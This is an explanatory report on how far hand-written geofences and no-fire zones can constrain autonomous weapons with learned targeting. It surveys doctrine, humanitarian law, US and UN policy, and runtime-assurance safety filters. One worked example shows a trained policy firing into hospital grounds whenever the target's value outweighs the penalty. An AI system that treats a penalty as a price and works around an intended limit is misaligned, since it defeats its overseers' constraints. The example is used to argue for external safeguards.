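# How far fixed no-fire zones can bound a weapon that has learned its targeting

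## What a no-fire zone is and what a learned targeting policy is

A no-fire zone is an area on a map into which a commander has forbidden forces to fire. Staff officers draw these zones for gun crews and pilots, whom they count on to read the line and understand its purpose. In a weapon that finds its own targets, software has to apply the line instead. For example, a small armed drone circling over a town might carry a camera and a recogniser, a program that has learned from many thousands of labelled pictures to tell a rocket launcher from a bus. It also carries a digital map on which a staff officer has outlined the town's hospital. If a launcher drives into the hospital's car park, the recogniser gives it a high score and the drone's software lines up a shot. A short piece of ordinary code, written by hand, then compares the coordinates of the aim point with the outline, finds the point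 inside it and blocks the shot.

The question is how much that short piece of code can guarantee when everything upstream of it was produced by training. This matters most for an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. There is little public evidence on trained systems of this kind operating inside an enforced no-fire zone. Most conclusions about them have to be drawn from related cases: military rules for human crews, unarmed drones, and weapons that don't use learning.

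### Areas and lists in military doctrine

*Joint Fire Support* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for coordinating artillery, aircraft and naval guns, prohibits fires "or their effects" inside a no-fire area. A unit of any size may set one. Its boundary should follow terrain that troops can recognise, if possible, but it can also be defined by a series of grid references or a radius around a point. Maps show the area as a black outline filled with diagonal lines, labelled with the headquarters that set it and the time it takes effect.

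A restrictive fire area is less strict than a no-fire area. The commander sets restrictions, and only fire that exceeds them, or has effects that exceed them, needs coordination with the headquarters that set the area. For instance, a commander might bar unguided shells from a district but leave guided ones unrestricted.

The US manual groups both measures among the restrictive measures, whose stated purpose is to safeguard friendly forces, and neither began as a way to protect hospitals. NATO's doctrine for fire support (2015) refers to friendly forces "or objects". The measures are connected to hospitals and schools through a separate document, the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, defines this as a list of objects or entities that international law or the rules of engagement (a force's standing orders on when it may use force) protect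 from the effects of military operations. It is expressly not a target list, because nothing on it is a target. A restricted target, by contrast, is a valid target that carries conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult some agency first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a newer version, sorts protected facilities into two categories. The more sensitive category includes medical facilities (even military ones), schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, prisoner-of-war camps, and dams whose failure would flood civilians. The other includes housing, markets, stadiums and most public utilities. Each facility gets a functional code in an intelligence database, and the instruction encourages analysts to outline the facility with a polygon. Staff can then overlay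 the no-strike list on a map in their command software.

Because a list of polygons is not itself an order to gunners, *Joint Fire Support* requires the staff to review the no-strike list for every fire plan and build the appropriate coordination measures from it. It warns that failure to do so may kill or injure civilians. At this step, the staff draw the line around the hospital in the opening scene.

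The laws of war place duties on the people who plan and order attacks, but do not draw that line. Commanders use areas and lists to carry out those duties and for other purposes. Under NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, guidance may be stricter than the law for policy reasons but never more permissive. An entity may be on the no-strike list because of law, an agreement, alliance policy or the rules of engagement. Germany made this point in a reservation to an earlier edition, *AJP-3.9* (2016), stating that because an entity may be listed for policy reasons, attacking it does not always break the law. A drone that treats all outlines alike will therefore be stricter than the law in some places. Outside the outlines, the law still applies in full, but the map does not help the drone comply with it.

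### Exceptions, and what a programmer does with them

US doctrine prohibits firing into a no-fire area, with two exceptions. The headquarters that set the area may approve fire into it, one mission at a time. When an enemy force inside the area attacks a friendly force, the commander under attack may also fire back if they judge immediate protection necessary and use the minimal force needed to defend the unit. NATO's definition likewise allows fire with temporary authorisation or when an adversary engages from within the area, but it does not limit the amount of force.

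The no-strike list has similar exceptions. A school used to store weapons loses its protection, but normally the regional commander or a designated deputy must take it off the list before anyone may strike it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff waive that step when intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or when troops are taking fire from the building.

The rule that armies use is less fixed than code that blocks every shot into a polygon, so someone has to decide how the code handles exceptions. If the programmer leaves them out, the drone will not help a patrol pinned down by fire from the hospital grounds. The programmer can instead let headquarters lift the restriction for one mission, which stays close to doctrine but makes the limit only as dependable as the officers and the radio link behind it. Letting the drone detect for itself that an enemy inside the zone is shooting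 at friendly troops would undo much of the zone's purpose. A trained muzzle-flash detector would then determine when the fixed rule applies, and one false detection would open the hospital to attack. The doctrinal exception also depends on a commander's judgement of necessity and minimal force, which a sensor cannot measure.

Software already applies these lines to fire missions planned by people. The US Army and Marine Corps process requests for artillery and air support on a system called AFATDS, which can store coordination measures and check each fire mission for violations of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this check as part of processing a mission and do not describe any lock that would stop the gun from firing.

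A no-fire zone is "fixed" in the sense that training cannot alter it, but it need not be permanent. Commanders move and cancel coordination measures as the battle shifts, analysts update the no-strike list continuously, and US forces must check every target against the latest version before an attack. A drone out of radio contact has only the version it took off with.

### What training produces

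In machine learning, a policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the sensors report now and, sometimes, what they reported earlier. A programmer can write such a rule by hand. For a learned policy, developers choose a form with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well on training data or in a simulator. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, and working it out from the numbers afterwards would take research that might not succeed.

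"Learned targeting" covers several jobs, and a given weapon may have learned only one of them. The most familiar is recognition. A recogniser takes an image and returns labels with scores, say 0.93 for "rocket launcher" and 0.05 for "bus". Developers train it on images that people have labelled. Its scores measure resemblance to those images, so a high score may mean very little for a kind of object that was not among them.

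A weapon that recognizes objects still needs a way to choose which to strike, in what order, or whether to wait. A handwritten rule could do this, such as "attack the nearest object that scores above 0.9", in which case only the score is learned. Developers can also train a program to make the choice, either on records of what human operators chose or by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward.

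Steering carries out the choice of target by controlling the weapon's approach, height and moment of release. Conventional autopilots steer with equations that engineers wrote and can analyse, but reinforcement learning can also produce a steering policy. Some designs merge all of these jobs into a single network that turns camera pixels into motor commands. Such a network need not contain a list of recognised objects that an engineer could inspect.

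A geofence is a boundary, set in coordinates, that software enforces on a vehicle or weapon. Its main attraction is that it does not depend on recognising objects. If the boundary holds, it holds whether the recogniser has labelled a vehicle in the car park a launcher or an ambulance. The software can remove objects inside the boundary from the list of candidate targets, override a steering command, or block the weapon's release. If a single network merges these stages, the software can check only the final commands.

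The no-fire check can still depend on the learned parts of the weapon, however. To test whether an aim point lies inside the hospital outline, the code needs the aim point's coordinates, which the drone calculates from its own position, the angle of its camera and the distance to the object. If a trained tracker supplies the angle and has slipped from the launcher to a van beside it, the code will run correctly but test the wrong point. To keep the check independent, a designer has to give it position and pointing data that do not pass through the learned parts.

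### A penalty in training and a limit outside it

Developers can keep a learned policy out of a zone by penalizing violations during training or by blocking them afterwards.

The zone can be included in training through a penalty in the reward. Suppose the simulator gives the policy a reward *V* for destroying a target and subtracts a penalty *P* for each shot that lands in the zone. If a shot destroys its target with probability *p* and lands in the zone with probability *q*, its expected score is *pV* − *qP*. Training pushes the policy towards the action with the highest expected score.

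In an example with invented numbers, the drone has two possible targets. A launcher in the hospital car park is worth 100, and a shot at it succeeds with probability 0.8 and is certain to land in the zone. A truck on an open road is worth 40, and a shot at it succeeds with probability 0.9 and lands far from the zone. The truck scores 0.9 × 40 = 36 whatever the penalty, but the launcher's score depends on the penalty.

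| Penalty | Value of launcher | Score for launcher in the zone | Score for truck outside | Shot that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 36 | launcher |
| 44 | 100 | 80 − 44 = 36 | 36 | neither |
| 60 | 100 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 36 | truck |
| 60 | 200 | 160 − 60 = 100 | 36 | launcher |

With a penalty of 30, the best-scoring policy fires into the hospital grounds because the expected gain exceeds the penalty. This is not a malfunction, since the developers set that penalty. Doubling it to 60 prevents the firing in this case, but the best-scoring policy would still fire into the grounds at a launcher worth 200.

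A larger penalty lowers the risk of hitting the zone that training tolerates, but does not eliminate it. If no target is ever worth more than 200, a penalty of 1,000 gives a negative score to every shot that is certain to land in the zone. Real shots are rarely certain, though. If the 100-point launcher is moved to a spot just outside the boundary, where a shot has a 3 per cent chance of straying into the zone, its score is 80 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 50, which again beats the truck. At these values, training favours the launcher for any risk below 4.4 per cent. Nobody chose that threshold; it follows from the other numbers.

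Training produces a network that scored well in the simulated towns used in training, which is not exactly the best-scoring policy, and its behaviour in a different town is an extrapolation. Very large penalties can also swamp the other rewards and leave a policy that never fires. Some researchers replace the penalty with a budget and train the policy to keep its expected number of violations below a set figure. This makes it clearer what is being controlled, but a limit on the average over many missions does little to protect a particular hospital on a given night.

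A hard constraint is enforced outside the policy. When the policy produces a command to fire at the launcher in the car park, a separate component compares the command with the no-fire zone's boundary and replaces it with a command to hold. Engineers call this component a safety filter, and there is a body of mathematics on when one can guarantee that the constraint holds. The filter does not use the launcher's value in its calculation, so raising that value from 100 to a million would not change the result.

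A filter does not remove uncertainty either, because one that works from an estimated aim point can pass a shot that strays into the zone. But an engineer chooses the filter's safety margin openly, records it and can defend it to a superior, and training cannot reduce it. If developers keep the filter running during training, hitting a launcher one metre outside the line earns full reward. The policy will then learn to work right up to the line, so it matters a great deal exactly where the line runs and what it limits.

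### Where the vehicle flies and where the weapon lands

The word "geofence" comes from vehicles, and a consumer drone's geofence limits where the aircraft can fly. The counterpart in US doctrine is the no-fly area, airspace in which no aircraft may operate without authorisation. A no-fire area limits where munitions may go. If both areas cover a hospital and its grounds, a drone hovering a kilometre away can obey the no-fly area and still put a missile through the hospital roof. A drone directly above the roof breaks the no-fly area, but it doesn't break the no-fire area if it fires only at a target far outside the grounds. Showing that a learned controller never flies across a boundary is therefore not enough to show that it respects a no-fire area, which takes a further argument about where the munition goes.

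The two limits are most alike for a loitering munition, which NATO describes as a small, non-reusable aircraft, launched from the ground against surface targets, that can stay up for several hours and can usually be redirected in flight. The aircraft is itself the weapon, so its last position is the point of impact. It can still fly over the zone without attacking anything in it, though it could crash there if its engine failed.

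Doctrine bars a weapon's effects from the no-fire area as well as the fire itself, so checking only whether the aim point lies inside the hospital grounds is not enough. Suppose the weapon can injure people 60 metres from the burst, usually lands within 10 metres of its aim point, and aims with a location error of up to 15 metres. To keep effects out of the grounds, the filter must refuse every aim point within 60 + 10 + 15 = 85 metres of the boundary. If the grounds measure 200 by 150 metres, the forbidden region for aim points grows from 30,000 square metres to about 112,000, nearly four times the mapped area. A smaller warhead would reduce that region. The right zone for the software therefore depends on the weapon as well as the hospital, and a single polygon for all munitions will be too small for some and too large for others.

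A no-strike list alone is less restrictive than this. US analysts estimate the hazard area around each aim point and look for protected objects within it, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that a lawful target's proximity to a protected site does not rule out attacking it. The commander has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Anyone who turns a no-strike list into a geofence therefore has to choose whether it protects a site only from being targeted or from all weapon effects. The stricter rule is much easier to program because it doesn't require weighing harm against advantage.

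A target can move into a no-fire zone after a munition is released. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres during a 20-second flight. It can be well clear of a hospital when the system checks at release, and a munition homing on it can then follow it through the hospital gate. If a munition steers after launch, the system has to keep checking until impact and be able to divert or disarm it late in its flight.

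### Forbidden ground and permitted ground

An exclusion zone, as used here, is a geofenced area where the system may not use force. The system may search for and attack targets only inside a permitted area.

Some measures in military doctrine resemble permitted areas, but they remove only the need to coordinate. Any weapon may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that set it. A kill box, a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace, lets aircraft attack surface targets on similar terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state for both that the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to each shot, and that the area does not authorise indiscriminate fire. A human crew in a free-fire area must still establish that the vehicle ahead is military. If a drone's software treats "inside the permitted area" and "recogniser score above 0.9" as sufficient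 grounds for attack, it relies entirely on the recogniser to meet that duty.

Exclusion zones and permitted areas also have opposite defaults when information is missing. If a town has a clinic that nobody has mapped, exclusion zones alone leave it open to attack, because they allow fire everywhere outside their outlines. A permitted area that covers only a stretch of road outside town protects the clinic. Loss of navigation has a similar effect. A drone that cannot tell where it is cannot confirm that it is aiming into the permitted area, so a plain reading of the rule blocks the shot. Under an exclusion rule, the drone cannot confirm that it is aiming into a forbidden zone, so a plain reading allows the shot unless the programmer has written in a default to hold.

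In most practical designs, planners would combine the two by cutting the protected sites out of a permitted area. Removing the hospital and its 85-metre margin from a permitted area two kilometres square leaves about 97 per cent of it. Within that remaining area, no boundary separates the launcher from the bus, and the choice between them depends on what the system has learned.

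## What the laws of war and national rules require

A few rules in the laws of war concern places, but many more concern circumstances. A programmer can turn a rule about a place into a polygon on a map, because the software needs only a position and perhaps a date to apply it. A map can't show the facts that a rule about circumstances may depend on, such as what people near the target are doing, what the attacker expects to gain, or whether anyone has delivered a warning.

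Most of these rules come from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which almost every state has joined, and from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which has more than 170 parties. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law that binds everyone.

### Zones that the two sides agree on

The closest thing to a geofence in the Fourth Geneva Convention is its article on neutralised zones. These zones, set up in areas of fighting, shelter the wounded and civilians who take no part in hostilities. The two sides must sign an agreement that sets the zone's geographical position, administration, food supply, supervision, start date and duration. A programmer could enter the position and dates into a geofence almost unchanged.

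Hospital and safety zones normally lie further from the front, and a state can mark them out in peacetime. The opposing side takes on the special duties attached to a zone when it agrees to recognise the zone. The Conventions include a model agreement for this, which requires a zone to be far from military objectives, have no military defences, and keep troops and military supplies off its roads, even in transit. In return, nobody may attack the zone in any circumstances.

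Protocol I adds demilitarised zones, to which the parties agree not to extend their military operations. The agreement may be verbal, but it should describe the zone's limits as precisely as possible. All combatants and mobile weapons must be out of the zone.

Coordinates capture the boundary in all three cases, but not the conditions under which the agreement stays in force. Under the model agreement for hospital zones, inspectors who find a breach give the offending side five days to correct it. If it does not, the other side may declare itself no longer bound. A material breach of a demilitarised zone also releases the other side from the agreement, although the people inside keep whatever protection the ordinary rules give them. If one army moves howitzers into a demilitarised valley, the other army's drones will still not fire there until an officer decides that the breach is material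 and sends them a new map.

Such zones are also rare. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina respected one north of the islands, a circle of sea about 20 nautical miles across where hospital ships could wait. Most hospitals in most wars have been outside any agreed zone. General rules protect them wherever they are, and the opposing army can lawfully operate all around them.

### Duties that no boundary can express

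Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A civilian bus qualifies only while it is carrying soldiers, so a bus that is a lawful target can become a protected object within an hour, on the same road.

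Protocol I also forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single one. Even if a permitted area covers a whole district, the attacker must therefore direct the weapon at particular objects inside it rather than at the district as a whole.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A target's position affects both the harm and the advantage but doesn't fully determine either. An attack on a rocket launcher in an empty street at three in the morning might be lawful, while an attack on the same launcher in the same spot on market day might not be. The military advantage can also change while the launcher stays in place, for instance if it runs out of rockets and its crew abandons it.

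The attacker must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to check the target and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. Its October 2025 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, cites the continuing duty to cancel as evidence that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves. A polygon loaded before take-off is such an instruction. It can stop a shot into hospital grounds, but it cannot call off a shot at a target on a road outside the polygon if a school party comes round the corner.

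Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the warning has been ignored. The presence of wounded soldiers on the wards, their rifles in a storeroom awaiting collection, or armed sentries at the gate does not count as a harmful act. A recogniser could therefore detect rifles in a hospital that is still fully protected.

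To apply this rule, software would need to determine what the act was, whether it was harmful in the legal sense, when the warning was sent, whether it reached anyone who could act on it, and whether the time allowed was long enough to move patients. Only the last of these involves a number, which a person has to choose.

### The hospital under the law and under the geofence

The drone from the opening example has a fixed exclusion zone that covers the hospital grounds and an 85-metre margin around them. The table compares what the law requires with what the software does in six situations, assuming the programmer has written no exceptions.

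| Situation | What the law requires | What the fixed zone does |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher is in the hospital car park and the attacker has given no warning | Normally a warning and time to comply | Blocks the shot |
| The launcher keeps firing from the car park after the deadline | An attack may be lawful if the expected harm to patients is not excessive | Blocks the shot |
| A launcher is 70 metres outside the grounds | The commander weighs the expected harm against the advantage | Blocks the shot |
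| A launcher is 200 metres outside, beside a bread queue | An attack may well be disproportionate | Allows the shot |
| An ambulance is 300 metres down the road | Nobody may attack it | Allows the shot |
| The hospital's staff and patients have moved to a school across town | The school now has a hospital's protection | Allows a shot at the school |

In the second row, the zone is stricter than the law. The launcher's crew have forfeited the hospital's protection, the warning has expired, and a commander with a small enough warhead might lawfully attack, but the software still blocks the strike. An army may accept this in exchange for a dependable limit, since the law does not require it to take every lawful shot. However, the launcher can then keep firing rockets at people, and the enemy has a reason to park there again.

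The fourth row shows the opposite failure. The aim point is well outside the margin, so it passes the geometric check, but people 20 metres from the launcher are within the warhead's 60-metre injury radius. Widening the zone around the hospital would not help them unless it reached the bakery.

When the hospital moves to the school, its legal protection moves with it, because the law protects the medical unit, which can be mobile or temporary. The no-fire zone stays around the old building. The drone would not attack that building even if enemy troops had turned it into a command post, and the zone would not stop it from attacking the wards in the school gymnasium. Protocol I invites the parties to tell each other where their fixed medical units are, but a unit is protected even without notification. An attacker who never received the new coordinates still has to take feasible steps to find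 out what the school contains.

### The American directive

National rules can turn these general duties into requirements on a machine. The best-known example is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must also show through testing that a system completes its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

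The 2012 version of the directive had the time limit but did not mention geography. The area added in 2023 corresponds to a permitted area. The directive sets no maximum size for this area, and the standard is the commander's own intention. A commander who intends the drone to search for and attack targets across a whole province for a day would satisfy this clause if the drone stayed in the province, though the laws of war might still forbid the mission.

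The drone needs a radio link to fall back to an operator. If the enemy jams that link, the drone can only end the engagement, and its designers have to decide how a munition already in its dive should do that. It may need a safe place to crash or a way to disarm its warhead.

The clause also doesn't specify how a system must stay inside its area. A handwritten check outside the learned policy would meet the requirement. On paper, a policy trained to turn back at the boundary would too, if it passed the tests. The directive relies on testing and on senior officials to tell good designs from bad. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's description of the 2023 version, those officials must review any autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. Exemptions include supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to defend a ship or base.

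That version may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have been made public by early December, although the department could have issued one without announcing it.

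A revision could alter the geographic requirement directly, or change which weapons it covers. CSIS favours treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system and updating the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions, but not replacing them. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risk of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the danger if a revision reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement or shortened the testing that would show whether a weapon stays in its area.

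### Every possible strike

The ICRC argues that people must judge, before activating an autonomous weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. This judgement has to cover the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. A soldier who fires an ordinary missile at a launcher has chosen the target, place and moment, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon has chosen a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and does not know what will match it, or exactly when or where. Each resulting strike is still an attack whose lawfulness people have to judge, and they cannot leave that judgement until later because nobody intervenes after activation.

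The ICRC's conclusion depends on when an attack begins. It holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon, but acknowledges that some lawyers would say the attack begins when an object triggers the weapon. If they are right, the duty to verify the target would arise when no person is in a position to carry it out. The ICRC supports its view with the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

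An example with invented numbers shows why area and time matter so much to this duty. Suppose one civilian vehicle a minute enters the drone's permitted area, and the recogniser mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, independently each time. Over a 20-minute activation, 20 vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. Over six hours, 360 vehicles pass, and the chance is about 30 per cent. An area with two such roads would have roughly twice as many vehicles. An officer might be able to watch one stretch of road for 20 minutes and know what is on it, but could hardly foresee an afternoon's traffic across a whole town.

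Restricting a weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time reduces the number of cases the user has to foresee, but it does not make an attack in any of those cases lawful. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a launcher will attack it in a small permitted area just as it would in a large one. The ICRC therefore combines geographic limits with several others. It would permit only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It would also cap the number of engagements and allow use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. A person would supervise the weapon as far as feasible and be able to deactivate it in time. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

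Restricting targets to things that are military by nature also makes recognition easier. A weapon looking for a submarine's sonar signature is less likely to strike a merchant ship, whereas one meant to find utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed may strike the same model of truck carrying families fleeing the fighting. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. Sensor readings of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may be similar to those of a soldier reaching for one.

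Customary law bans a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or one whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a system too opaque for its user to understand, predict or explain fails this standard, and compares using one to firing blind. It is most concerned about systems whose behaviour can change through learning after an attack has begun, but it also lists weapons that use machine learning in general among those likely to fail.

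A fixed exclusion zone answers part of that objection. If it works, the user knows some places the weapon's effects will not reach, whatever the network has learned. Freezing the network before take-off removes the risk that it changes in flight. Even with both measures, the user does not know which vehicle inside the permitted area the network will choose, so the weapon could still fail the first test, which requires it to be directed at a specific military objective. A state defending such a weapon would need evidence about the network as well as the boundary.

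Mines offer a precedent for this dispute, because a mine is a crude autonomous weapon that its victim sets off. In 1996, states agreed on rules that included marking, fencing and monitoring some minefields and limiting how long certain mines stay live. These rules restricted place and time, but the mines still could not distinguish a soldier from a child. Within a year, most states decided that the rules were inadequate for mines aimed at people, and they banned those mines in 1997. The ICRC draws the same lesson for autonomous weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a minefield can outlast a war by decades, while a drone's battery lasts for hours.

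### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the meeting, also records that the Russian delegate supported human control over these weapons but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. In March, the United States was also among the states that considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

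There is a reasonable case for this position. The ICRC itself accepts that existing rules cover autonomous weapons and impose strict constraints, so a commander who releases a drone over a crowded market without knowing what it will hit is already breaking the law. A treaty limit in square kilometres would also be hard to set sensibly, because one square kilometre could hold tens of thousands of people in a city and nobody in mid-ocean.

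Much of the disagreement is over who decides what the general rules mean for a particular weapon. If each state decides for itself, one may accept flying a drone over a village for an hour while another does not, with no common text to settle the difference. The ICRC gives this as a reason for a treaty, noting that states already disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Without an agreed standard, the attacker's own lawyers determine how large an area the drone may operate in over the people below.

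### The expert group's text and the 2026 review conference

States have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the 1996 mine rules, and since 2017 they have done so in a group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report with elements for a possible instrument, but left open whether that instrument would be binding.

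The drafts clearly provided for geographical limits. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the chair's working draft of that December, said states should ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including through limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a system could undertake by itself. That draft was not the agreed text. By July 2026, the restriction to targets that are military by nature had gone, and the ICRC called for its return in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another revised draft dated 3 September, a day before adoption. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

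The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted elements to the preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, they include a description of the weapons concerned, a requirement for control and human judgement with details of how people exercise them, and measures to reduce risk across a system's life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The summary did not mention area, duration or number of engagements. The December list is therefore good evidence of what delegations were discussing, but not of limits that all of them accepted.

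At talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed referring to good-faith human judgement and care instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States had argued that the priority is for machines to carry out commanders' intentions, which does not always require a person to control each step. For example, a missile-defence gun that fires faster than a sailor can react may serve the captain's intention better than manual aiming would. Critics reply that intention at launch is a weak safeguard if the situation changes later.

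During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the phrase the chair used after adoption, it applies only to judgement. Read literally, that phrase could allow the control to come from something other than a person, such as a geofence. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye stated on record that it understood the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard and requiring no constant direct human control. It also read the text as leaving room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A permitted area and a set of exclusion zones are mission parameters of this kind.

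At the same session, the chair clarified that the text covers a weapon that receives only a category of targets and works out for itself which objects belong to it. A weapon sent against a specific group of targets that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation, can fall outside the text. A drone ordered to attack any rocket launcher in the permitted area would therefore be covered, however tightly its planners had drawn the area.

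The group recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the elements and decide what work should follow. Austria and the ICRC wanted the next step to be negotiating a binding instrument. When the conference met in Geneva in November 2026, its members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), and they settled for more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and noted that it left open whether any future measures would bind states. No treaty currently sets a specific limit on the area or duration of an autonomous weapon's mission.

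### What a legal review has to establish

Article 36 of Protocol I requires its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be able to anticipate how the system will operate in normal or expected use. If learning software changes how the weapon selects or engages targets, the state must review it again.

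The legal texts prohibit attacks on a protected hospital, and the US directive requires engagements to stay within an intended area. Neither the legal texts nor the directive specifies an acceptable failure rate for the boundary check, a number of test flights, or the navigation error at which the system should stop firing. Two armies could adopt the same geographic rule, one with software that holds the boundary on every flight and one with software that loses it whenever the satellite signal drops. A reviewer of the hospital drone would have to learn how reliably its software holds the boundary from engineers, who can sometimes prove that a limit will hold and can otherwise test it in the air.

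## What can be proved about a fixed limit around any policy

Nobody can list everything a learned policy might do, so engineers base their proofs on the component that checks its commands. If they can prove that this component keeps the drone within its limits for every command it could receive, they don't need to understand the policy.

Runtime assurance means supervising an untrusted controller with a trusted monitor and a fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, points out that the check gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. An army could retrain the drone's targeting network every week and keep the same proof. The proof would cover only the boundary, though, so lawyers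 would still have to review how each new network chooses its targets.

### States with a way out

The proof starts from the drone's state, the numbers that describe its motion, such as position, height, speed, heading and bank angle. The allowed set contains every state that obeys the rule at this moment. If the rule forbids flying over the hospital, the set contains every state in which the drone is not over the hospital.

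A vehicle can obey the rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything, so it is in the allowed set, but no driver could stop it in time. A filter therefore has to keep the vehicle in a smaller set of states, called a control invariant set, from each of which some available action keeps it in the set. For the car, one such set contains every combination of distance and speed from which the brakes can still stop it before the wall.

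A backup manoeuvre, such as braking a car or turning an aeroplane away, keeps the vehicle inside the limit. Engineers write it by hand and analyse it in advance. Many US F-16s carry a system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, on a 2016 training flight, it saved a student pilot who had passed out, working without any sensible input from him.

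Checking only that a policy's next step breaks no rule does not guarantee that the policy will never break one. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state system. The first state is safe, the second breaks no rule but leads only to the third, and the third is forbidden. The check lets the policy move to the second state, after which neither the policy nor the backup can prevent the violation. Checking any fixed number of steps ahead has the same flaw, because the path to an unavoidable violation can be longer than the number of steps checked.

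The filter can solve this problem by checking whether the next state lies in the invariant set. Suppose the drone starts inside the set. If the policy's command would keep it there, the filter passes the command. If not, the filter orders the backup manoeuvre, which by definition also keeps the drone inside. The drone is therefore still inside after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step, however the policy chooses its commands.

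Finding the safe set is the hard part. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and even a simplified aircraft model can have eight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes onboard software that avoids computing the whole set. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state for a fixed time. The state belongs to the safe set if the simulated path never breaks a limit and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe, such as the end of a completed turn. The software therefore has to predict only the backup's behaviour, not the policy's.

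### Blending, barriers and shields

A filter that switches abruptly to the backup can jerk the aircraft about. Singletary and colleagues instead mix the two commands:

k = (1 − λ)k_desired + λk_backup

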